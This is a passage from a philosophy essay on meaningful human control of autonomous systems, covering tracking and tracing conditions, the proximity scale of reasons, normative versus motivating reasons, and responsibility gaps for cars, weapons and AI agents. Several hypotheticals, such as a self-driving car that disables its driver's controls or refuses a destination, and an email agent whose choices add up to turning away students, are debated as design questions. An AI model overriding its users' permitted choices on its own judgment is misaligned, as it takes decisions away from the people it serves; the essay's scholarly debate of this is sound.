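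Adams and Clarke defend Nozick by defining Peg's method narrowly: she relies on the look of a red barn, which no fake could have. A theory of control should not adopt this defence, because a manufacturer could then claim that its car's method of detecting red barriers works perfectly. Barrington raises the general problem of how to define a method, asking whether the grandmother's was eyesight, looking at her grandson, or looking at family members at 11:20 on a Thursday. Nozick gives no principled answer. For a car, the natural answer is to test the whole vehicle as people have put it on the road, with all its sensors and software.

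This would also change what we hold fixed. Nozick fixed the grandmother's method so that the family's lie would not count against her. But a car might detect pedestrians well with a camera and switch in fog to another sensor that often misses them. If we hold the camera fixed, the car passes even though it often misses pedestrians in fog. The test has to include the switch, and by the same reasoning a good backup sensor should count in the car's favour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven kept Nozick's wording about using a particular method, so we need to read "method" as the whole sociotechnical system.

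In Barrington's strangest example, an official authorises a nuclear strike, confirms that it has wiped out a whole country, and concludes that his friend Frank, who was there, is dead. Unknown to anyone, a person could have survived by standing on their head, covered in tin foil, with a mouth full of tomato juice, while humming the birthday song. Barrington argues that Frank doing this would be a smaller departure from reality than the bomb never falling. So if Frank were alive, he would have survived this way, and the official would still believe he was dead. Nozick's theory therefore implies that the official does not know that Frank is dead, which seems wrong.

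A car might likewise fail to recognise a pedestrian in a costume and posture that nobody has ever adopted, and it would be unreasonable to conclude from this alone that the car is not under human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can avoid this conclusion because they require responsiveness only on a sufficient number of occasions, so they can ignore absurd possibilities. Nozick cannot, because condition 3 determines which situations count. But the looser requirement also lets people dismiss situations that later turn out to matter. Before the fatal crash in 2016, for example, an engineer might have dismissed the possibility of a white truck that looked like a piece of the sky.

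## Whose reasons a system must respond to, and which kind

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did not specify whose reasons these are. They required only that the reasons belong to some human being, such as an operator, designer, programmer or legislator. They gave a partial answer for self-driving cars. The car should always follow the public authority's traffic rules and sometimes the unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not one driver's idiosyncratic interpretation of them. This is reasonable for traffic, but it gives little help when the people involved with some other machine want different things from it.

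### The commander who breaks the law

A system can respond to someone's reasons even when those reasons are bad. So Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as under control in their example of a commander who knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack. The weapon does not respond to many morally relevant facts, but it does respond to her reasons and to the battlefield features she wants it to respond to, so they conclude it meets the tracking condition. It also meets the tracing condition, because she understands what the weapon can do and can see that others may blame her.

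A theory of responsibility needs this result, because if a system were under control only when it behaved well, a commander could escape blame by choosing a weapon that behaves badly. But the example also shows that "relevant" has two senses here. The laws of armed conflict are surely relevant to an attack, and the weapon does not respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that it responds to "the (wrong) relevant moral reasons" of the commander, so a reason is relevant here because of who has it. Elsewhere they argue that current military robots are likely to fail the tracking condition because they cannot track the reasoning that international law requires, and there a reason seems to be relevant because it is a good one.

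### The proximity scale

In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio proposed a way to sort the reasons that can bear on what a system does. They took the idea from the philosophy of action, which studies how people's reasons explain their behaviour. In her 1957 book *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished doing something intentionally, such as opening a door, from acting with a further intention, such as entering a flat to steal. She distinguished both from an intention not yet acted on, such as going to the cinema tonight. Intentions can therefore be nearer to an act or further from it.

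Michael Bratman later argued that intentions for the future are usually parts of larger plans, which people use to coordinate their activities over time and with one another. Alfred Mele called intentions to act now proximal and intentions to act later distal. Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms can be reasons too, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio classed these as even more distal, because norms organise plans much as plans organise intentions.

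These philosophers wanted to make sense of what people do, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied the same structure to the behaviour of cars and other systems. Their proximity scale orders reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour, and a reason's position depends on time and complexity. A proximal reason, such as the intention to brake, is close in time to the behaviour and usually too simple to break down further. A distal reason, such as the plan to drive home safely, comes earlier and affects the behaviour only through simpler reasons, such as the intentions to take a certain road and to slow down for a bend.

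How proximal a reason is depends only on its position relative to other reasons. A vehicle on Mars may respond to an operator on Earth after a delay of about 14 minutes, but the intention to steer around a crater is still more proximal than the plan to explore the crater's far side.

Suppose a car steers right. The driver may intend to leave the highway, and may also be going home, planning an early night and hoping to do well at work the next day. These reasons all explain the same movement, and they range from the most proximal (leaving the highway) to the most distal (doing well at work). Reasons at different levels typically belong to different people. Drivers and other users have most of the intentions and plans, while governments express their reasons through laws that constrain those plans. A taxi passenger may plan only to reach a certain address, with no intention about any particular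 turn.

The scale is useful because a system can respond well at one level and badly at another. In the fatal crash of 2016, for example, the car would have braked if the driver had pressed the pedal, but it did not respond to his more distal reason to arrive alive. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio concluded that more automation can give people more control if it makes the system respond better to more distal reasons.

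However, a reason's complexity does not always match its distance in time. An intention to take a certain exit in two hours is simple but distant in time, whereas a wish to drive considerately is complex and applies now. Veluwenkamp notes that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not define the scale exactly, and it is unclear which of these two reasons would be more distal on it.

### Two rules and two drivers in a hurry

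Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also showed how an engineer might use the scale to settle conflicts. Their example is an algorithm with two rules:

1. Follow a proximal reason only when no more distal reason conflicts with it.
2. Of the reasons that pass rule 1, follow the most proximal.

A driver on a road with a 120 km/h limit presses the accelerator to reach 150 because he wants to be home for the start of a football match. His intention to speed up is the most proximal reason. It fits his plan to be home on time but conflicts with the speed limit, a legal norm and so more distal than both. Rule 1 therefore excludes the intention, and also the plan if he must speed to be on time. Rule 2 then selects the most proximal reason that remains, perhaps his intention to stay on this road, and the car continues at 120. Most people would probably accept this result.

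Now suppose that the driver is rushing a heavily bleeding passenger to hospital. He still intends to speed up, and his plan is to reach the hospital as soon as possible. The speed limit is still the more distal reason, so the car again continues at 120. The rules depend only on where each reason lies on the scale, and those positions have not changed.

At least two changes could repair this. Legislators could write an exception for emergencies into the speed limit, which would remove the conflict. Or the car's designers could add the preservation of life as a further reason and rank it as more distal than the speed limit, which seems plausible because preserving life is a more general reason. But nearly any plan serves some general value if we describe it broadly enough. The football fan could say that he is driving for friendship or personal liberty. Somebody therefore has to decide which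 values the car will take into account and in what order, because the scale doesn't settle this.

The underlying problem is that more distal reasons, those further from behaviour, are not necessarily more important. A law may be more distal than a driver's plan and still be trivial or unjust. If a government banned cars from taking people to a demonstration, a car that followed the two rules would not take them there.

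Mecacci and Santoni de Sio said that their algorithm favours safety and society's rules over individual freedom, and that a different policy could put some proximal reasons first. Two of their stories illustrate this conflict. Lucy insists on driving herself home through thick fog, and her car lets her until it has to swerve around a wreck she has not seen. John, whose car is driving itself, reaches the same wreck and wants to keep going. His car disables the pedals and the steering wheel, pulls over and calls the emergency services, while a voice orders him to put on his safety vest and help.

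Lucy would probably thank her car because it served her plan to get home safely, whereas John's car overrode his plan because of a duty to rescue. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio wrote that they were not advocating cars like John's, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track. A manufacturer that always ranks distal reasons first has therefore made a political choice about how far society may direct an individual's journey.

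### What moves people and what counts in favour

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio put intentions, plans, goals, values and norms on their scale. Veluwenkamp objects that these are not, strictly speaking, reasons, and that the tracking condition is ambiguous between two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act. On the philosopher Donald Davidson's influential account, it consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is something that counts in favour of acting, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

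Motivating and normative reasons can diverge because people make mistakes. In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative reason. Conversely, she could know that it will rain but fail to see this as a reason to take an umbrella. This distinction is separate from the one between proximal and distal reasons, since someone can be wrong about a single turn or about a whole career.

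Veluwenkamp argues that a system under meaningful human control must track normative reasons. The tracking account derives much of its plausibility from theories of individual responsibility, such as Fischer and Ravizza's, and these have to concern normative reasons. A drug addict with an irresistible craving responds to a motivating reason, because she wants a high and believes that the drug will give her one. She still lacks control, because she cannot act on the facts that count in favour of stopping. For the same reason, he thinks a smart heating system should follow its owner's moral reasons rather than the owner's moral reasoning, which may be faulty.

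The argument is convincing about the purpose of control, but it is hard to apply because designers have no direct access to the facts that count in favour of an action. They can only build in what they or others believe those facts to be. The distinction between the facts and beliefs about them still matters, because it gives designers grounds to correct a system that faithfully follows a mistaken belief.

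Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises a different objection. A car that tracked only normative reasons might refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed for an owner who wants revenge, and few people would mind. But it might also refuse to drive a gambling addict to a casino where he means to lose his child's college fund. His decision is terrible, but Kozlovski doubts that the car should overrule it. One remedy, from Siebert and colleagues, is to set explicit moral limits on what the system considers, which could exclude a passenger's reasons for choosing a destination.

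Veluwenkamp could reply that respect for a person's choices is itself a normative reason, so the gambler's choice of the casino counts in favour of taking him there. This would handle the case, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh his choice against the child's future.

The unlawful commander also fits this reading poorly. The law gives her a normative reason not to attack, but her weapon does not respond to it, so the weapon seems to fail the tracking condition after all. The best way to defend the original verdict may be to point out that guidance control requires only a capacity to respond to reasons, which a person can have without using it. The system includes the commander, and she could have recognised the law as a reason and left the weapon in storage.

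### Reasons that belong to nobody in particular

If the tracking condition concerns normative reasons, there is a further problem about who is responsible. Some reasons are agent-relative, which means they refer to the person who has them. If I should visit my mother because she is *my* mother, the reason is mine in a way that it is not yours. If I should visit her because the visit would create some happiness, the reason is agent-neutral, and visiting someone else would be just as good if it created as much happiness. Classical utilitarianism, which holds that people should do whatever produces the most happiness, treats all moral reasons as agent-neutral. Many other forms of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results, do the same.

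Veluwenkamp uses this distinction in an argument with three premises:

1. Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible if a sociotechnical system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in attributing that responsibility.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play this part.

He concludes that the account is incompatible with any view on which all reasons are agent-neutral. He supports the first premise by pointing out that responsibility gaps led people to demand meaningful human control. They worried that nobody would be responsible, and that nobody could find out who was. Suppose we counted a weapon as under control if and only if it always chose the option with the fewest casualties. This would be a noble aim, but if the weapon killed someone unjustly, the account would not help us find the person responsible.

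His evidence for the second premise comes from people who developed the account. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio wrote that identifying who has the reasons lets us determine who is in control of a system. Calvert and colleagues wrote in 2018 that drivers are fully responsible for what a vehicle does to the extent that it fully responds to their intentions.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. If classical utilitarianism is true, any fact that gives a self-driving car's operator a reason to want the car to stop gives its designer the same reason. Since the two share all their reasons, establishing that the car tracked the right ones doesn't tell us which of them is responsible. Motivating reasons would not cause this problem, because beliefs and desires always belong to a particular person.

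The argument is valid, and the second premise seems weakest. It describes what some supporters have written, but the 2018 paper already has a second condition meant to connect a system to a responsible person. The third premise seems right, although people who share reasons are not interchangeable. The operator can brake and the designer can improve the sensors, so we might assign responsibility according to what each could have done. But then their abilities, rather than the tracking condition, would determine who is responsible.

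Veluwenkamp sees three ways out for supporters of the account:

- They could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would commit a theory of control to rejecting many versions of consequentialism.
- They could define tracking in terms of motivating reasons, but would then lose the support of the theories of individual responsibility.
- They could give up the claim that tracking helps to assign responsibility and leave that task to the tracing condition.

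He prefers the last option, which appears to have the fewest drawbacks, but it changes what the tracking condition is about. A system could respond perfectly to facts that favour its actions even if those facts were no particular person's reasons. We would then have grounds to call its behaviour good, but it is less obvious why we should call it humanly controlled. On this view, the human part of meaningful human control comes almost entirely from tracing.

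### The reply from roles

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, try to keep the link between tracking and responsibility for AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps. In their example, the principal (the person on whose behalf an agent acts) heads a research group, and her agent answers her email and arranges her meetings. She has to keep unpublished work confidential because she belongs to a certain institution, and she has to make time for certain students because she supervises them. Baum and colleagues argue that her roles make these reasons hers. Confidentiality may ultimately rest on considerations that apply to everyone, but it enters her instructions to the agent through her position. An agent that tracks such reasons is tracking her reasons, and she can be responsible for what it does.

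A lifeguard is a simpler example of how this could work. Everyone has a reason to want swimmers not to drown, but the lifeguard has a special duty to watch this pool this afternoon. If a child drowns while the lifeguard is reading, we know to ask the lifeguard for an explanation. A strict utilitarian might object that the duty is only a useful way to divide up work and that the underlying reason still belongs to everyone. So the reply seems to be a modest version of Veluwenkamp's first way out. It requires only the reasons that the agent tracks to be agent-relative.

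Baum and colleagues accept that their reply narrows the account, which can now assign responsibility through tracking only where a principal's roles supply the reasons. They limit their own analysis further, to a single human principal. It does not cover several people who share oversight, agents that negotiate with one another, or institutional principals such as a company or a ministry.

These limits exclude much of what the 2018 account was meant to cover. A self-driving car tracks the reasons of drivers, manufacturers and legislators at once, and their different roles give each of them a reason to keep pedestrians safe. If the car hits a pedestrian, it has failed to respond to a reason they all had. Their roles can tell us what each owed the pedestrian, but we would still have to find out who fell short.

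### When reasons do not single out one act

Even if everyone agrees on whose reasons count, those reasons may not favour one option over the others. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination, and borrows an example from Raz in which someone must choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinetist. Perhaps neither career is better, but it would be strange to call them exactly equal in value. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would make law the better choice, but for many people it would not settle the matter. Raz thought that in most choices reason permits several options and requires none of them.

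People can often compare options without a common unit. Kozlovski notes that there is no unit of justice, but that rejecting immigration applicants because of their names is clearly less just than using fair quotas. Underdetermination occurs when reasons leave several options open even after a careful comparison, and more information or computing power would not help to choose between them.

Kozlovski argues that existing accounts of tracking do not deal with reasons that leave a choice open. Normative reasons often do, and moral limits on what a system considers can still leave several acceptable options. To test the proximity scale, he imagines soldiers who mutiny over unpaid wages. Their commanding officer could negotiate with them or punish them, and must weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Kozlovski thinks it would be absurd for a computer to give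 each consideration a precise weight and calculate the best response.

This objection is a little unfair to the scale, since Mecacci and Santoni de Sio ordered reasons by their closeness to behaviour and did not claim to measure their value. But it is a good objection to the two rules. If the officer's competing reasons are equally distal, the rules give no answer. If one is more distal, they give one only because someone has decided that distal reasons should take priority.

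Kozlovski leaves the question of what a system should track in such cases to future research, but describes two approaches from the wider literature. If the choice is open because a standard is vague, people can adopt a more precise version of it, even if they choose that version arbitrarily. The philosopher Ruth Chang instead holds that the options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She argues that a person can then commit to one option and so create a new reason to choose it.

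A minimal requirement might be that the system avoids every option that the reasons rule out, and changes its behaviour when the reasons change enough to rule out another. It could choose among the remaining options in any way, even at random. This would be harmless for a car with two good routes home, but a series of acceptable choices can add up to an unacceptable pattern. The email agent that Baum and colleagues describe declines each meeting for a sensible reason, but over a week it turns away a disproportionate number of students who need supervision.

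Random choice would also be hard to defend when the stakes are high. Kozlovski considers a system that recommends patient A for an organ transplant when it could reasonably have recommended patient B. A doctor who has to justify the recommendation cannot simply cite A's age, because other facts favour B. Some theorists think systems should make no recommendation in such cases, but Kozlovski replies that this could make the systems much less useful if such cases are common.

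Chang's idea also suggests that people could make the commitment before the system has to choose. A transplant committee could decide that, whenever the medical reasons leave the choice open, the organ goes to the patient who has waited longest. The system would then have a definite reason to track, and the doctor could explain it to patient B.

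## The tracing condition and the person who must understand

The tracing condition concerns the person who must answer for what the transplant system recommends. Long before anyone applied the idea of tracing to machines, philosophers used it to explain how people can be responsible for what they do after losing control of themselves.

### The drunk driver and the pilot

Suppose a drunk driver hits a pedestrian. He is too impaired to avoid the accident, so he seems to lack the control that responsibility requires. But his responsibility traces back to his earlier choice to drink, which he made knowing that he would drive home and that driving drunk could cause an accident. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that tracing can also clear a driver, for example if someone secretly drugged his tea.

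Tracing requires knowledge as well as control at the earlier time. Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, contrasts the drunk driver with a motorist whose judgment fails because of a new medicine's side effect that he could not have known about.

Responsibility can trace back to another person too. In a well-known example, a captain tells Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, and threatens to have all of them shot if Jim refuses. The philosopher Kamm argues that responsibility for the death traces back to the captain, who created the choice.

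Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend tracing to cases that involve several people and machines, and find a precedent in aviation. Modern aircraft have collision-avoidance systems that make them swerve and coordinate with nearby planes. In a split-second emergency the pilot normally defers to the system, but may override it in some situations, such as when the other plane's pilot is obviously overriding that plane's system.

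Suppose a pilot ought to prevent a collision but the cockpit gives him no way to do it. At that moment he is as helpless as the drunk driver. In earlier work, van den Hoven argued that before a pilot enters his work environment, he should check, or have someone check for him, whether it will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and didn't, his responsibility for the collision traces back to that failure. Van den Hoven calls this duty to check a meta-task responsibility, and it applies to anyone who operates such a system or helps to deploy it.

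No pilot can inspect everything, so he has to rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If he was not at fault, responsibility may trace back to those who failed to make his task possible. Designers also have a duty not to make the pilot's check impossible or unduly difficult. They would violate this duty if they designed a cockpit display that hid whether the avoidance system was switched on, even if no accident happened. The pilot's own duty seems to presuppose that he may refuse to fly if he finds a fault. If he would lose his job for refusing, part of the responsibility presumably traces back to his employer.

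### The two parts of the condition

In full, the tracing condition requires at least one human agent, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who meets both of these requirements:

- (a) The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world.
- (b) The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of how the system affects the world and the role they occupy.

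Part (b) comes from the ownership condition in guidance control. The word "legitimate" matters because a junior employee does not meet part (b) just by expecting the company to blame them unfairly.

Part (a) can be very demanding. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes how accurate the weapon is compared with one that people operate, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that we can't assume commanders can judge all this just because official procedures require it. Part (b) can also fail in practice, since people who depend on computers for their decisions may come to feel less responsible for the results.

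One person may meet part (a) while another meets part (b). Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the morally relevant decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training with it. Nobody intends to misuse the weapon, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think there is a responsibility gap because no individual meets both parts.

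The example also shows why the condition matters before anything goes wrong. The programmers could warn the commanders but see no need to, and the commanders might hold back if they knew what the programmers know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend tracing to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, and to help find someone to blame afterwards.

### How much understanding, and whose

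The words "or is in a position to understand" make the condition easier to meet, perhaps too easy for the example of the programmers and commanders. The programmers could probably have worked out that people would blame them for letting commanders use a weapon that the programmers knew to be unreliable. If so, they met both parts of the condition and there was no gap. The paper's verdict that there was a gap makes better sense if part (b) requires actual awareness, and its discussion of the example does mention an agent "being aware" that the machine's behaviour will be attributed to them. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) also supports this reading, because its version of the condition requires a person who has sufficient knowledge of the system, sufficient moral awareness of their role, and the capacity to comply with it.

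The same question is open for ordinary actions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* asks whether blame requires awareness that an act is wrong, or only the capacity to be aware of what makes it wrong. For machines, the answer may depend on whether the purpose is to assign blame or to prevent harm. An engineer who never opened the test report on her desk may well deserve blame, but she can't use its findings to prevent harm. Designers who want to prevent harm should therefore aim for actual understanding. They could test for it by asking operators to predict what the system will do in an unfamiliar situation.

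It is also unclear whether a group can meet the condition jointly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven first mention the understanding of "one or more" people, but then require at least one person who meets both parts. The programmers and commanders together have all the understanding the condition requires, but this does not close the gap. The requirement looks too strict for a large system, where no single engineer knows every component in detail. But the pilot may have others inspect the plane for him, so presumably a person can understand a system partly through other people's reports. A group could then meet the condition by informing one of its members. If the programmers had briefed the commanders properly, the commanders would have met both parts.

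Even when several people understand a system, it can be hard to say what each of them controls. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, van de Poel and Sand (2023) discuss an example from the philosopher Gunnar Björnsson in which three people, unaware of one another, each pour some of a substance into a lake. Any two of the amounts are enough to poison it, so each person could point out that the lake would have been poisoned without them, yet all three seem equally responsible. Van de Poel and Sand suggest that it might be enough if there is some possible situation in which a person's act would have made the difference, although they suspect this condition is too weak. Three engineering teams that each relax a safety margin could be in the same position. Whether we should blame them would also depend on whether they could have known that the small changes might be dangerous together.

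The condition also leaves unclear whether one qualified person is enough. A manufacturer might train a single safety officer who understands the system perfectly and knows that others may blame her, and leave everyone else ignorant. The condition, read literally, would be met even if she had no power to stop a release. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask more of designers, who should ensure that the various people along the chain are capable of their tasks and well aware of their responsibility. It seems best to treat one qualified person as the minimum for control, and to aim for a system in which everyone with real power over the outcome understands enough to use it well. The knowledge needed depends on the role, so a minister who approves a weapon needs to know different things from the soldier who launches it.

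### Choices whose results nobody could foresee

Part (a) covers the possible effects of using a system, but some effects are very hard to foresee. Vargas argued in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that many apparently good examples of tracing fail to meet the knowledge condition on responsibility. On his version of this condition, a person is responsible for an outcome only if they could reasonably have foreseen it at some suitable earlier time.

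Vargas's best-known example is Jeff, a middle manager who lays off a group of employees rudely and insensitively. Vargas supposes that Jeff is by now such a jerk that he lacks control over how he does this. Jeff became a jerk because, at 15, he deliberately began acting like one to attract girls. He could not have foreseen the layoffs then, yet it is natural to blame him for how he treated the employees and to trace this back to his decision at 15. Vargas sees three options: give up tracing, refine the knowledge condition, or accept that we are responsible less often than we suppose.

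If we keep both tracing and the knowledge condition, a designer's early decisions cannot make her responsible for results that were unforeseeable at the time, even if those decisions caused them. Matthias's responsibility gap has much the same structure. A manufacturer that wants someone to remain responsible would then need to make further decisions after release, such as reviewing the system's behavior and deciding again whether to keep it in use. Later reviews may allow people to foresee results that nobody could have foreseen at the design stage.

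Fischer and Tognazzini (2009) reply in *The Truth about Tracing* that it depends on how we describe the outcome. At 15, Jeff could not have foreseen that he would fire those employees on that day, or perhaps that he would fire anyone. But he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly, and they think this is enough.

Fischer and Tognazzini deal with Vargas's other examples differently. Ruben, who is excited about a football game and has had a few beers, throws his four-year-old niece in the air as he always does. He fails to catch her and she breaks her leg. He could not have foreseen that he *would* drop her, but he could have foreseen that he *might*. Paulina takes her small son to a park in Florida and freezes with fear when an alligator attacks him. Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that she is responsible for failing to save him, but if she is, they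 would trace her responsibility to her negligence in not learning about the local wildlife before the trip.

This reply implies that designers are responsible for more than Matthias thought. The maker of his robot dog could not have predicted the gallop, but could surely have foreseen that a robot that learns new ways of moving might run into a child. Designers would also have a duty to learn about the places where people will use their system. A company that tests a car only in California and sells it in Norway can't excuse a crash by saying it never thought about ice. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci similarly conclude that a commander with enough knowledge and training can be culpable for knowingly deploying an unpredictable weapon that goes on to kill civilians.

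However, almost any harm is foreseeable if we describe it generally enough. All car designers know that some people will die in cars, but this doesn't make them blameworthy for every death. We could limit the reply by requiring a description specific enough to suggest a precaution. Foreseeing only that something might go wrong with a robot dog gives its designer little to act on, but if she foresees that it might run into children, she can limit its speed.

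Shabo accepts that the reply may work for Jeff, but points out that it relies on Jeff having decided to become a certain way. Other people may become morally insensitive gradually, with no point at which the danger should have been obvious to them. He suggests tentatively that they could be responsible for the cumulative effect of their free actions even if they could not have foreseen it at any particular time. Software can change similarly, through hundreds of small updates. But Shabo's suggestion is about a single person, and it is hard to apply to a company where different people made the updates and some have since left. A company could avoid the problem by assigning someone to review the updates together, so that there is a time when the danger should be obvious.

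Some philosophers think tracing is unnecessary. As Flummer reports in *In Defense of Tracing*, Matt King argues that recklessness or negligence fully explains the agent's responsibility in these cases, and Andrew Khoury argues that people cannot be responsible for the consequences of their actions. On Khoury's view, as Shabo describes it, a person is equally blameworthy whether or not the bad consequence happens. A designer who carelessly releases a dangerous system would be just as much to blame if, by luck, the system hurt nobody. This would give designers a reason to take care from the start, but it is less helpful to victims, who usually want someone to answer for the injury itself.

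### The four responsibility gaps

So far, responsibility has mostly meant being open to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility and argue that AI can create a gap in each.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Blameworthiness for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control | An avoidable car crash that no individual could predict or prevent |
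| Moral accountability | A duty to explain one's reasons and actions to others in some circumstances | A doctor cannot explain to a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI |
| Public accountability | A duty of public agents to explain their actions to a public forum | A government relies on a private company's system that is hard to scrutinise |
| Active responsibility | A duty to promote certain shared goals and values, and to prevent harm | Engineers or managers consider only the technical benefits of AI |

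They think the culpability gap existed before learning machines. It was already hard to blame any individual for what a bureaucracy or company did, because so many people contributed to it. AI adds more participants and makes the process harder to predict and explain.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that tracing helps with all four gaps. Its most direct purpose is to make blame fairer by preventing both scapegoating, where people blame someone who had no fair chance to avoid the harm, and impunity for avoidable accidents. Tracing need not identify a culprit for every accident, since Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable.

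For the two accountability gaps, it matters *who* understands the system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes private contractors who could not or would not explain mistakes in the digital systems that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. An engineer at such a contractor might meet both parts of the 2018 condition, but a family that lost its benefits would still get no explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore want public officials themselves to remain able and motivated to understand the system and explain its decisions. Similarly, the doctor must be able to explain the diagnosis to the patient. So tracing can close these gaps only if the person who understands the system is also the person who owes the explanation, which is more than the 2018 condition requires.

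Active responsibility can fail in two ways. A manager may sincerely believe that it isn't her job to limit the harm that her company's products do to people's privacy. Part (b) could help because it would require her to see that others may rightly blame her. Soldiers may know that they must use a weapon lawfully but be unable to resist pressure from their superiors to do otherwise. They could meet both parts of the 2018 condition and still fail in this way. The 2021 version does better because it includes the capacity to comply with one's role, but this capacity depends heavily on training and on what superiors tolerate.

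### Taking responsibility before having control

Active responsibility looks forward, and van de Poel and Sand argue that people can take it on for things they do not yet control. They accept that blame requires guidance control. They define forward-looking responsibility as an obligation to see to it that something happens. This normally requires control too, but not complete control. For example, the director of a public transport company is responsible for its passengers' safety, and so has to make sure that the company hires qualified drivers and maintains its vehicles. The director must be able to ensure safety in normal circumstances, but need not be able to prevent every accident, such as one caused by a storm.

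In another example, a resident worries about traffic safety in her neighbourhood but has no power to install speed bumps or lower the speed limit. It would be unreasonable for others to make her responsible for it. But if the city council fails to act, she can take on this responsibility herself and then try to gain the control she needs, perhaps by organising her neighbours or running for the council. Van de Poel and Sand think this is reasonable if she has good grounds to believe she can find a workable way to make the streets safer and acquire enough control over it.

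The programmers who understood the weapon could do something similar. They don't control how commanders use it, but they could take responsibility for its safe use and ask to help train the commanders. Taking on such a responsibility is usually praiseworthy but not required. Van de Poel and Sand think it can become a duty, depending on how serious and urgent the problem is, whether the person has or could acquire unique abilities to deal with it, and how closely they are already connected to it. On all three grounds, there is a strong case that the programmers have this duty.

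This idea has limits. A new responsibility can conflict with a person's existing ones, and trying to gain control can create new risks. Employers could also misuse the idea by pressing people to take responsibility for systems they have no real prospect of controlling. Van de Poel and Sand hold that a government can give a diplomat the task of resolving the conflict in the Middle East, but that this becomes her moral responsibility only if she voluntarily accepts it. An officer whose ministry orders him to answer for an autonomous weapon has not voluntarily accepted responsibility for it. Even an officer who volunteers takes on only a duty to gain control of the weapon. Whether he is to blame for a particular death still depends on how much control he had, or could have had, by then.

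## Whether a machine can respond to reasons

The tracking condition assumes that a system made up partly of machines can respond to reasons. One might object that machines respond only to inputs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of tracking makes this objection easy to raise, because the mercury in a thermometer follows the temperature of the room without having a reason to rise.

### The thermostat

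A thermostat does more than a thermometer, because it turns on the heating when the room gets cold. Wheeler mentions a similar device, the Watt governor, which controls the speed of a steam engine. Its weights swing outwards as the engine speeds up, which reduces the flow of steam. The thermostat would have behaved differently at a different temperature, and the governor at a different speed, so both seem to pass the counterfactual test with respect to those facts.

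A person who turns on the heating because her guest is cold treats the guest's discomfort as a reason to turn it on, and she can weigh that reason against the cost. A thermostat doesn't treat anything as a reason, and it would heat an empty house just as it would an occupied one.

A critic can therefore object to the account on either reading of "responding to a reason". If it means treating something as counting in favour of an act, a device like this cannot do it, and "tracking reasons" is only a metaphor. If it means changing with the inputs, even a thermostat can do it, and the condition seems too weak to ground moral responsibility.

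The objection that the tracking condition is too easy to meet is weaker than it looks. A thermostat that its owner can adjust is under human control, and a theory of control should count it as such. The condition also gets harder to meet as more reasons become relevant. It is easy to build a device that follows the temperature, but very hard to build one that follows everything that matters in an attack on a village. The objection that tracking is only a metaphor is more serious, and philosophers have made the argument behind it mainly against autonomous weapons.

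### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two arguments against autonomous weapons, both meant to hold however good the technology becomes. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) explains the first, which holds that a programmed machine can exercise moral judgment only if people can reduce moral judgment to a complete list of principles. The philosopher John McDowell thought this was impossible, because any set of rules, however subtle, would eventually give an answer that strikes us as wrong. The article replies that programmers may not need to write the principles down, since a machine could infer its own from a large set of sample cases.

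The second argument applies even to a weapon that behaves well. Purves and colleagues accept that such a weapon might be better than a soldier at detecting the relevant facts and carrying out a sound decision in time. But they argue that it would not act for the right reasons, because taking something as a reason involves an attitude, such as a belief that it counts in favour of the act, and machines cannot have such attitudes. They compare the weapon to a sociopathic soldier who cannot appreciate moral reasons, and think we should be uneasy about sending either to war.

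How much this matters depends on how the weapon compares with human soldiers. In an example from Philosophical Disquisitions, a soldier with sound moral judgment selects the wrong target 20% of the time, and a weapon with no moral judgment does so 5% of the time. Purves and colleagues accept that a large enough difference could outweigh their objection. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) goes further, arguing that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also rejects the objection as unsound.

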